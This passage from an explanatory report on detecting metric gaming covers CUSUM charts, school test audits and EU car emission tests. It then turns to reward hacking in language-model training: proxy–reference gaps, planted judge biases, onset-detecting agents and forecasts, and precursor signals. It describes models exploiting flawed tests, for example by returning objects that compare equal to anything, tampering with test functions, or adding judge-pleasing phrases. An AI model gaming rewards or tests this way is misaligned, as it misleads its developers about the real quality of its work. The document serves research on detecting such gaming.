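| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

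Many textbooks give 465 readings between false alarms for h = 5. That figure is for a two-sided chart, which also sounds an alarm when the gap narrows.

All these figures depend on the analyst knowing the true baseline average and standard deviation, as the software company SigmaXL points out. With only 16 baseline readings, the average has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. If the estimated average is too low by that amount, every later z is too high by 0.25, and the interval between false alarms falls from 931 readings to 142.

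### School audits and training runs

A detection delay of ten readings can last an hour if the indicators are measured every six minutes, but it lasts about 20 years with NAEP, which normally takes place every two years. Giving the state test every year doesn't shorten this delay, because a new gap between the two tests can be calculated only when both have new results.

The shift to detect may also be small. The standard errors given earlier for two-year changes on NAEP and a state test imply a standard error of about 0.08 SD of pupils' scores for the gap between them. Since 2009 the average gap has been 0.05, or roughly 0.6 on the z scale. Detecting a shift of that size in a single state would take between 17 and 38 readings, or 34 to 76 years. Averaging 50 states would cut the noise to about a seventh, so the same shift would be detectable in about two readings. But averaging works only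 if the states started gaming at about the same time, and it can't identify which of them did.

In AI training, developers can run an evaluation every few training steps. If they run one every 20 steps, ten readings take 200 steps. But frequent evaluation also creates more chances for a false alarm. A run of 10,000 steps gives 500 readings, and with h = 5 the probability of at least one false alarm is around 40%.

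Correlation between readings makes false alarms more frequent. Two evaluations 20 steps apart test almost the same model, often on the same questions, so a reading that is too high by chance is often followed by another. Suppose neighbouring readings correlate at 0.5, readings two apart at 0.25, and so on. The noise in a long sum then has three times the variance it would have with independent readings. By a rough approximation, false alarms come about once in 100 readings instead of once in 931. To restore the original rate, the developer would have to more than double h, which would roughly double the delay. Using only every fourth reading would also work, since those correlate at just 0.06, but collecting ten of them would take as long as collecting 40 of the original readings. ISO's *Control charts*, the international standard for the method, lists serial dependence among the special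 situations that need separate treatment.

In school data, the correlation between neighbouring gaps can be negative. If each gap is the change since the previous audit, an unusually low audit result widens one gap and narrows the next. When measurement error is the only noise, the correlation is −0.5, and false alarms are rarer than the rates in the tables.

### The fuel consumption of European cars

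A laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle determined the official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of cars in the European Union from the 1990s until a new procedure began to replace it in 2017. Fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions are proportional, so either can be used in place of the other. The official value was the target measure, and fuel consumption on the road served as the audit. Researchers usually report the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official value. Some excess is normal, because a laboratory can't reproduce all driving conditions.

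Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined data on 1.3 million cars from drivers, company fleets and magazine tests in eight countries. The average excess grew from 8% for cars built in 2001 to 39% for those built in 2017. Their longest single series comes from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. Set beside the policy dates, it looks like this:

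| Year | Carbon rules for new cars | On-road excess (Spritmonitor) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Voluntary commitments | 7% |
| 2007 | EU announces a binding standard | Growth speeds up after this year |
| 2009 | Standard becomes law | – |
| 2010 | – | 21% |
| 2011 | – | 24% |
| 2012 | Enforcement begins | – |
| 2015 | Standard applies in full | Growth across all sources stops after this year |
| 2017 | New test begins to replace the old one | 37% |

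Average official emissions fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. On-road emissions were 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017, so they fell only 10%, from about 184 to about 165 grams.

Reynaert and Sallee made the most careful attempt to establish when the change began, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019; journal version 2021). They used a Dutch company's fuel-card records of 66 million visits to filling stations by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. The excess of actual over official fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, then rose sharply, to more than 50% on average for 2014 models. The pattern was similar for all carmakers. They estimated that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

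Traffic, weather and driving habits also change from year to year. Reynaert and Sallee could allow for this because old and new models shared the same roads, so a rise caused by driving conditions would have shown up in older cars too. An earlier analysis that Tietge and colleagues cite found sharp jumps when carmakers redesigned a model. The jumps also point to the car or its test, since drivers have no reason to change their habits just when a new version comes out.

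The likely methods were mostly mundane. Carmakers paid the test facilities, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. Reynaert and Sallee describe taped seams, removed side mirrors and over-inflated tyres. Carmakers could also choose technologies that did especially well in the test. (Defeat devices, which recognise a test and change how the car runs, are a separate problem.)

There is strong evidence for an acceleration around 2007, but weaker evidence that gaming started then. The German series was already rising before 2007, while the Dutch one was nearly flat. The samples differ, since most of the Dutch drivers had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel. Carmakers also had some reason to game the test before 2007, because the official figures appeared in their advertising and on consumer labels. The timing can't isolate the effect of the EU standard either, because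 France and Spain introduced taxes or subsidies based on official emissions in 2008, as did Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

An analyst who took the start of enforcement in 2012 as the onset would have included five years of rapid growth in the baseline. The early response makes sense, because no carmaker met the standard when the EU announced it, and redesigning a range of cars takes years.

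A comparison group is harder to find. ICCT (2017), a report by the research organisation behind *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the EU with the United States, China and Japan. The excess of real-world over official fuel consumption grew rapidly after 2008 in both the EU and China. It grew much less in the United States, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. But the United States had fuel-economy standards too, so its carmakers also had a stake in the test results. US rules specify the test car in much more detail, and the contrast suggests that a loose test contributed to the growth in Europe.

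Statistical noise had little to do with the detection delay. Spritmonitor has about 10,000 cars for each build year, so even if the standard deviation between cars were 20 percentage points, the standard error of the yearly average would be only 0.2 points. The website had been collecting data since 2001, but the ICCT first analysed the discrepancy in 2012, about five years after the acceleration. The EU began to introduce the new test in 2017.

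The new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), started a new series. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the Spritmonitor excess for cars registered in 2018 is 30% against the old test's values and about 8% against the WLTP values. The excess against WLTP values then rose gradually to around 12% in 2023 and seems to have levelled off in 2024.

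Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a device that records their fuel consumption. Data from these devices show an excess of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023 for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids. This is higher than in the Spritmonitor data, probably because most Spritmonitor users drive private cars, which tend to have a smaller excess than company cars.

Plug-in hybrids, which drivers can charge from the mains, are much further from their official values. Díaz and colleagues put their on-road excess at 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for 2023. The newest data are in the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), published in September. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed them in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* and found that plug-in hybrids registered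 in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in official tests. A year earlier the figures were 138 and 28, so the official value fell while actual emissions rose.

It isn't clear how much of this divergence is gaming, even though it looks like a textbook case. The official value assumes that drivers cover a certain share of their distance on electricity, and the assumed share rises with the car's electric range. A longer range therefore lowers the official value even if drivers seldom charge the car. On-board data can't date the onset of any gaming because they begin in 2021, when carmakers already had reason to keep official values low, so there is no baseline from before that incentive existed.

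### Why the first alarms are the least reliable

Suppose a method catches 80% of classes that cheat and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 5% of 10,000 classes cheat, it flags 400 of the 500 cheating classes and 190 of the 9,500 honest ones, so about 68% of its flags are correct. If only 0.5% cheat, it flags 40 cheating classes and 199 honest ones, and just 17% of its flags are correct. The share of correct flags falls because fewer classes cheat, even though the method catches cheating and wrongly flags honest classes at the same rates.

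Few people have started gaming soon after an onset, so the second case is more realistic. They also tend to game less at first, which makes them harder to catch. If the method catches only 20% of early cheats, it flags 10 of them along with the same 199 honest classes, and fewer than 5% of its flags are correct.

Early data can also be poor. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first official on-board results for cars registered in 2021. It put the excess for petrol and diesel cars at 21.2%, based on only 7% of that year's new cars. The sampled cars were heavier than average, partly because a few manufacturers could collect data wirelessly. Once the data covered about 40% of cars registered in 2021, nearly the same calculation gave 18.5%. The Commission had said that one year of data was too little to identify a trend.

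Testing more series produces more false alarms. With 50 states, two subjects and two grades, an analyst has 200 series. A 2% false-alarm rate produces an average of four false flags per round, and the chance of at least one is 98%. The analyst could divide the 2% by 200, which keeps the chance of any false flag below 2%. But if the original test had an 80% chance of catching a shift, the stricter test would have only about a 21% chance. An inspectorate that runs CUSUM on 1,000 schools with h = 5 should also expect about one false alarm, on average, each time new readings arrive.

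Adding indicators can help or hurt, depending on how the analyst combines them. In this table, each sign separately catches 80% of gaming units and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

| Rule for flagging a unit | Gaming units caught | Honest units flagged | Correct flags if 5% game | Correct flags if 0.5% game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80% | 2% | 68% | 17% |
| Any of four independent signs | 99.8% | 7.8% | 40% | 6% |
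| Both of two independent signs | 64% | 0.04% | 99% | 89% |
| Both of two signs with related errors | 64% | 0.4% | 89% | 45% |

Requiring two signs misses more gaming but makes the flags far more reliable. The last row assumes that an honest unit with one false sign has a 20% chance of showing the other, instead of 2%, which halves the reliability of flags when gaming is rare. Two signs can be linked like this when they share an innocent cause. For example, a change in which pupils took the audit could produce wide gaps in both reading and mathematics. A wide gap and a high erasure count are a better pair, because few innocent causes would produce both.

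### Changes that look like an onset

Even a real shift in the gap may have a cause other than gaming, such as a new curriculum that lowers the carry-over rate. The analyst can check for this by comparing results only on topics that both tests cover. If the gap stays equally wide on those topics, the new curriculum doesn't explain it. If the gap disappears, the cause could be either the curriculum or teachers who neglected everything outside the target test. Comparing against schools that adopted the same curriculum without the stakes can help separate these two causes.

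The population may change instead. In the on-board data, the raw excess for combustion cars jumped from about 19% for 2022 to nearly 23% for 2023. The 2023 data covered only 13% of that year's new cars and probably included too many expensive models. When Díaz and colleagues weighted each type of car by its share of registrations, the 2023 figure was 19.2%, which removed most of the jump. Reweighting works only for recorded characteristics, so following the same units over time is safer where possible.

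A recalibrated audit or target can shift the gap overnight. Analysts can check for this by running the old and new versions side by side on the same units, as happened with the two European car tests in 2018. Without that comparison, an analyst might have mistaken the fall in the gap from 30% to 8% for the end of gaming. Changes in calculation can also shift the gap. Earlier ICCT work put the Spritmonitor excess at 14% for cars registered in 2022, but the 2026 analysis puts it at 11% to 12%. Joining figures from different editions could therefore create an apparent shift that never happened, so the whole series needs recalculating by one method.

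Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is easiest to miss when poor results trigger the stakes. A school where 18% of pupils usually reach the national norm might have an unlucky year in which only 14% do, and the district puts it on probation because the cut-off is 15%. The next year the figure returns to 18% without any change in teaching. The audit, which had no unlucky year, stays flat, so the gap between the two measures widens just after probation begins. To check for this, the analyst can leave the unlucky year out of the baseline, or compare the school with others that had an equally bad year but narrowly escaped probation. For the same reason, when a single extreme reading has raised an alarm, only later readings can confirm the shift.

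## Measuring the gap between training reward and independent quality during AI training

In AI training, a developer can score the same answers with both the training reward and an independent measure of quality within minutes, without having to match populations or test years. The developer can repeat this comparison every few steps. A trustworthy independent measure is hard to find, however, because a developer who had a reliable and inexpensive one would train on it.

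In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Each round is called a step, and a run may last hundreds or thousands of steps. The scorer can be a set of software tests, another language model that grades answers against written criteria, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because the algorithm relies only on the reward, it can also reinforce answers that score higher without being better.

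The target measure is the proxy reward, which the training algorithm is designed to raise. The audit measure is the reference reward, an independent score that developers record for the same answers but don't use in training. Researchers usually call it the gold, clean or true reward.

### A difference between two scales

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the proxy gap as the average proxy reward minus the average reference reward. Writing P and R for the two averages at step t:

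g(t) = P(t) − R(t)

g(t) − g(0) = [P(t) − P(0)] − [R(t) − R(0)]

The second line, the change since the starting model, is the same quantity as the gap in the school studies.

Measuring the gap relative to the starting model removes any constant difference between the proxy and the reference. A judge that adds two points to every answer has a gap of 2 before training begins, but it ranks answers exactly as the reference does, so the model can't exploit the difference. Differences in units are harder to remove. If the proxy runs from 0 to 10 and the reference from 0 to 1, a real improvement that raises the proxy score from 3 to 5 and the reference score from 0.3 to 0.5 widens the gap by 1.8.

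Dividing the proxy by 10 fixes that example, but there is no agreed conversion between a judge's marks and a test suite's pass rate. An analyst can divide each score by its standard deviation among the starting model's answers, but if the judge gave nearly all of those answers a 7 or an 8, the standard deviation is so small that any later rise looks large. Wahi therefore advises against comparing gaps between unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and recommends reporting the two rewards separately as well.

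Quality doesn't have to fall for the gap to matter. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic revision of a prompt raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting the vocabulary that the judge preferred. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. (This was optimisation of a prompt rather than of a model's parameters, but the same thing can happen in training.)

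### The curves of 2022

Human judgement would be the obvious reference reward, but collecting enough of it to draw a curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

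To make the scores comparable, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's confidence on a validation set.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, which leaves the model alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the reference reward:

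best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets the early gain and b sets how fast that gain erodes, and both take different values for the two methods. With best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

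The proxy scores were harder to fit, but grew roughly in proportion to d. This invented example uses a = 1 and b = 0.2, and a proxy that gains one point per unit of d:

| n | d | Proxy gain | Reference gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.5, and by then half of the proxy's gain is false. The share is one half for any a and b if the proxy rises in a straight line with slope a, because the gap is then bd², which equals the reference gain when quality peaks. A steeper proxy makes the false share larger. The fall in quality comes late and is easy to miss. Between the last two rows, the reference reward drops by only 0.05 while the gap grows by 0.55.

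Two mechanisms can open the gap. The milder one requires only a noisy proxy. If the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for noise. Each point gained on the proxy brings Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)] points of quality, or half a point when the two variances are equal. This widens the gap but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the second mechanism, in which answers are unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on examples where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

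Larger proxies degraded more slowly, and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better reference scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and reference rewards was almost the same, and its reference reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so no single divergence is a safe stopping point for both. If the reference reward is available, optimisation can stop at its observed peak, but using it to choose a checkpoint makes it partly a target.

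Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting model. Once K passes about log M, quality stops improving, and any further rise in the proxy is inflation. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only 2.3. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%). It leaves out constants that a developer would need to turn the limit into a training step, so it is better for planning than for identifying when metric gaming begins.

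In both studies the reference is a reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that such a reference does not capture mismatches between the labels and what people want, and that errors may be correlated between reward models. An error that the proxy and the reference share raises both scores, so the gap between them does not widen.

### Planting a bias in the judge

When a language model acts as the judge, it may have many biases at once, and nobody knows which of them training will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against a written rubric, and this is the clean reward. The other checks only whether the answer has one particular feature, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it does:

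proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

They tried four features as the planted bias: certain words or phrases, a tone of blessing or reassurance, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Each run used one bias and one task set, for eight runs in total.

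The two measures are already on a common scale here. The gap is half the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means it found the feature in 20% of them.

To date the onset, Wang and colleagues required the gap to reach a threshold and, at the same time, the feature to be common among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. They measured prevalence with a separate search for patterns in the text and averaged both signals over five steps. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they used three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which makes 12 pairs. The onset is the step that results from the most pairs, with ties going to the earlier step, and the interval runs from the earliest resulting step to the latest.

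| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a poor one does. It uses data from the first 60 steps, before any onset of gaming. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training for quality initially discouraged it, and it became established late. The pattern is plausible but based on only six runs.

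The interval for the format bias is wide because prevalence changed slowly in that run. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whereas in the other runs it rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. The structure was also hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for it directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

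No hacking appeared in the remaining two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them, and that longer training might have changed the result. A flaw in a judge therefore does not guarantee that the model will exploit it in a given run.

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a growing bias term while true quality stays flat or falls, but the onset rule does not measure quality. It would therefore also flag a model that added a polite closing line to steadily improving answers. Adding the line is still gaming under the definition used here, because it raises the score and nothing else, but it does not make the answers worse.

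### Dating the onset without the reference

Most developers have no clean reward to subtract, so Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors could date the six onsets from the training log alone. The log held the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus.

Their detector is a language model agent that can read any part of the log, run calculations and keep track of hypotheses. It typically compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut occurs and narrows down the step at which it spread. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and with two simple monitors. The monitors read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, and one also received the proxy score.

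| Detector | Total error (steps) | Total distance outside the intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Monitor without score | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
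| Monitor with score | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

The best detector was off by an average of 20 steps per run, and 82 of its 120 total steps of error came from the slow format run. The same language model did worse inside Claude Code, so the search procedure seems to have helped. Giving the simple monitor the proxy score didn't help, which is unsurprising because that score rises whether or not the improvement is real.

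These results are impressive for a detector that never saw the reference, but the task was easier than giving an early warning. The agent read the complete log after training had ended, including the late answers, where the shortcut was everywhere. A detector working during the run would not have those answers, and its detection delay could be much longer.

The comparison also can't give a false-alarm rate, because all six runs in it contained hacking and the two clean runs were left out. A detector that reported a shortcut in every run would not be penalized on this test, but it would be useless in practice, where many runs may be clean. This is of some concern because the agent sometimes got the date right and the cause wrong. For example, it dated the HealthBench tone bias to within seven steps but described it as padding with commentary.

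### Which benchmarks registered the damage

Wang and colleagues also tested the models after training. They used IFBench, which also measures instruction following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench itself for those trained on HealthBench. They also tested both groups on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Training | Benchmark in the same domain | Arena-Hard |
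|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 (IFBench) | 10.3 |
| VerInstruct, no planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| VerInstruct, format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Starting model | 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 |
| HealthBench, no planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| HealthBench, tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |

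On the benchmark in the same domain as its training tasks, every model that had learned a shortcut scored 3 to 11 points below the model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, only two of the six scored clearly lower, and two VerInstruct models scored higher than their clean counterpart. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may favor the same features that the planted biases rewarded. If so, Arena-Hard is a poor test for this kind of gaming, for the same reason that a parallel form of a school test fails to expose coaching.

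Whether training appears to have worked also depends on the baseline. The HealthBench models with the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model's 42.8, so a developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen a modest success. Both scored below the clean run, which reached 47.4, but a developer training against a judge with unknown biases has no clean run to compare with.

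### Three definitions of onset

Other researchers date the onset by the share of answers that are hacks instead of measuring a gap. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use the first step at which at least half the answers are hacks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use the first point at which hacks make up at least 25% of answers in two consecutive evaluations. Both teams trained models on programming problems with flawed tests.

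| Source | Threshold for onset | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap of 0.08–0.12 and prevalence of 15–30% | A planted feature in the text |
| Beigi and colleagues | 25%, twice in a row | Code with a score of at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the full ones |
| Deng and colleagues | 50% | Code that tampers with the tests or memorises the visible examples |

These differences can change the estimated onset by many steps. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100. The hack rate reached 25% near step 164 and was only about 40% at step 180, so a 50% threshold would have put the onset after step 180. Part of the earlier divergence came from programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the full ones. These programs inflate the score, but the strict definition of a hack excludes them.

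Deng and colleagues' definition of a hack can err in the other direction. In most of their runs, the prompt mentions a function that will run the tests but doesn't include it, so the model can write its own, easier version. They count any answer that includes such a function as a hack, even when the program also solves the problem. That is reasonable if the concern is the model's behaviour, but an answer that solves the problem adds nothing to the gap because its reward matches its quality.

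Each of these rules identifies a point when gaming has already become common, which is later than when it began. That may be good enough for deciding when to stop a run, but not for finding out what set the gaming off. Leads or delays measured against different rules also can't be compared with each other.

### Forecasting the onset before training

Repeating a run with the same settings does not reproduce the same onset. Deng and colleagues carried out 325 runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million answers. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five other runs with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%.

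Their simulator, SimHack, does better without carrying out the run it forecasts. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated answers from those probabilities, then updates the probabilities as training would, making rewarded behaviour more likely on that problem and, to some extent, on the others. The researchers estimated the strength of these effects from ten runs of the small model, then forecast eight sets of runs of the larger one.

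The simulator's median forecast error was 11.3%, and the correlation between its predicted order of the eight settings and the actual order was 0.85, against 0.67 for forecasts from five real runs. The simulator was barely better than the real runs at forecasting the 20th percentile of onsets, the early end of the range.

Both methods have an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, which uses a low learning rate. Runs that never reach the 50% threshold are assigned the final step as their onset, so the real and simulated runs in this setting probably all stayed below the threshold. Without this setting, the simulator's average error rises to 12.9% and the other method's to 26.9%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

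A model's initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of its onset. Sampling more answers per problem led to earlier onset, presumably because a rare trick is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. Starting with easy problems also tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

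The simulator forecasts a run without using any data from it, so it is not a detector. A developer could use the forecast to decide when to start checking more closely. But fitting the simulator requires earlier runs on the same problems with every answer already labelled as a hack or not, and those labels came from complete test suites.

### A precursor 40 steps ahead

Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the descriptions a model can give of its tests before it exploits them. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter programming model. The flawed tests had three known loopholes, one of which let the model pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. During training, the pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the full tests fell from its peak of 49% to 12%.

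At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs, which passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

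The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached its 25% threshold. That lead depends on both thresholds, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive, but they report that the score still crosses first when nearby values are used.

Better evidence comes from checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%. Twenty steps later, the rate was 5% for those with a low precursor score and 37% for those with a high one, so the score helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is low.

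However, the precursor lagged behind the reference reward. The pass rate on the full tests peaked near step 100, about 24 steps before the precursor crossed its threshold, so running the full tests throughout training might have alerted a developer sooner. The precursor is more attractive where the reference is impractical to apply to every new batch of answers, because the collection of programs needs labelling only once.

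The precursor score also measures what the model could do rather than what it is doing. When the researchers switched a hacking model to rewards from the full tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the precursor score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have falsely signaled current gaming for the rest of that run. The score did correctly indicate that the risk remained, because when the flawed tests returned, the hack rate was back at 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

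### From planted loopholes to real training

The models that learned to hack in these recent experiments had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance. They used that knowledge to produce the text patterns for CHERRL's prevalence condition, the hack labels for SimHack and the programs for the precursor test. An analyst facing an unknown loophole has no pattern to count. Real judges also have several biases at once, and Wang and colleagues left combinations of biases for later work.

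According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that reward hacks and loopholes in its training environments had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. This is evidence that hacking also occurs in commercial training at larger developers, but it doesn't show how large the gap between reward and quality was or how long anyone took to notice it.

Without a built-in reference, a developer has to pay for one, for example by having experts grade a sample of answers. Sampling error then limits how small a change in the gap the developer can detect. If experts pass or fail 200 answers at each of two checkpoints, and about half pass, the 95% margin on the change is about 10 percentage points. Cutting it to 5 points takes nearly 800 answers per checkpoint. Far fewer would be enough to detect a collapse like the one from 49% to 12%, but not the early widening of the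 gap. Combining successive readings with a CUSUM rule recovers some of the lost sensitivity, but the developer has to wait longer for a result.

Grading the same prompts each time reduces the noise, and so does less expensive grading, because it lets a developer grade more answers. Programming is the easiest case, because the developer can keep some of the tests out of the training reward and run them on every answer.

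## Hidden tests for the finished work of AI systems

Developers can also look for gaming in a finished program, without any access to the training run. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives a description of a program and a set of visible tests. It writes code, runs the tests and revises until they pass or its time runs out. The evaluator then runs the program on hidden tests that the agent never saw. The visible pass rate is the target measure and the hidden pass rate is the audit measure:

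gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The school studies had to subtract the gain on one measure from the gain on another. Here, if the empty program the agent starts from passes no tests in either suite, each pass rate is already a gain, so one measurement per suite is enough.

### Where the hidden tests come from

The easiest method is to split one pool of tests at random into a visible half and a hidden half. A program that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. But if the pool doesn't cover some part of the task, neither half will test it, and a program that omits that part will still pass both.

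A random split between visible and hidden tests also catches honest mistakes. Suppose a problem has 33 tests, of which 10 are hidden, and a program written without gaming the tests mishandles 3% of possible inputs. If the tests are independent, the program has a 50% chance of passing all 23 visible tests and a 26% chance of failing at least one hidden test. About 13% of such programs would therefore fail a hidden test after passing all the visible ones.

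Evaluators can instead write hidden tests that combine features the visible tests check separately. If the visible tests check that a database can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, a hidden test might require all three in one query. This exposes programs that handle each feature only in isolation, but the hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, so the carry-over rate is likely to be below 1 even for honest work.

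A parallel benchmark is a newly written set of tasks that matches an existing public set. It checks the model rather than a particular program, because the model may have seen the public tasks and their answers in its training data. Its value depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty.

### Grade-school arithmetic, written twice

The best-known example concerns GSM8k, a public collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a parallel set, GSM1k, commissioned from human writers. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a requested number of solution steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. They also discarded problems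 until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

To check that the two sets matched, they showed people four problems from GSM8k and one from GSM1k and asked for the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8k, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both. Koretz and colleagues used outside districts for the same purpose in 1991, to calibrate their new test.

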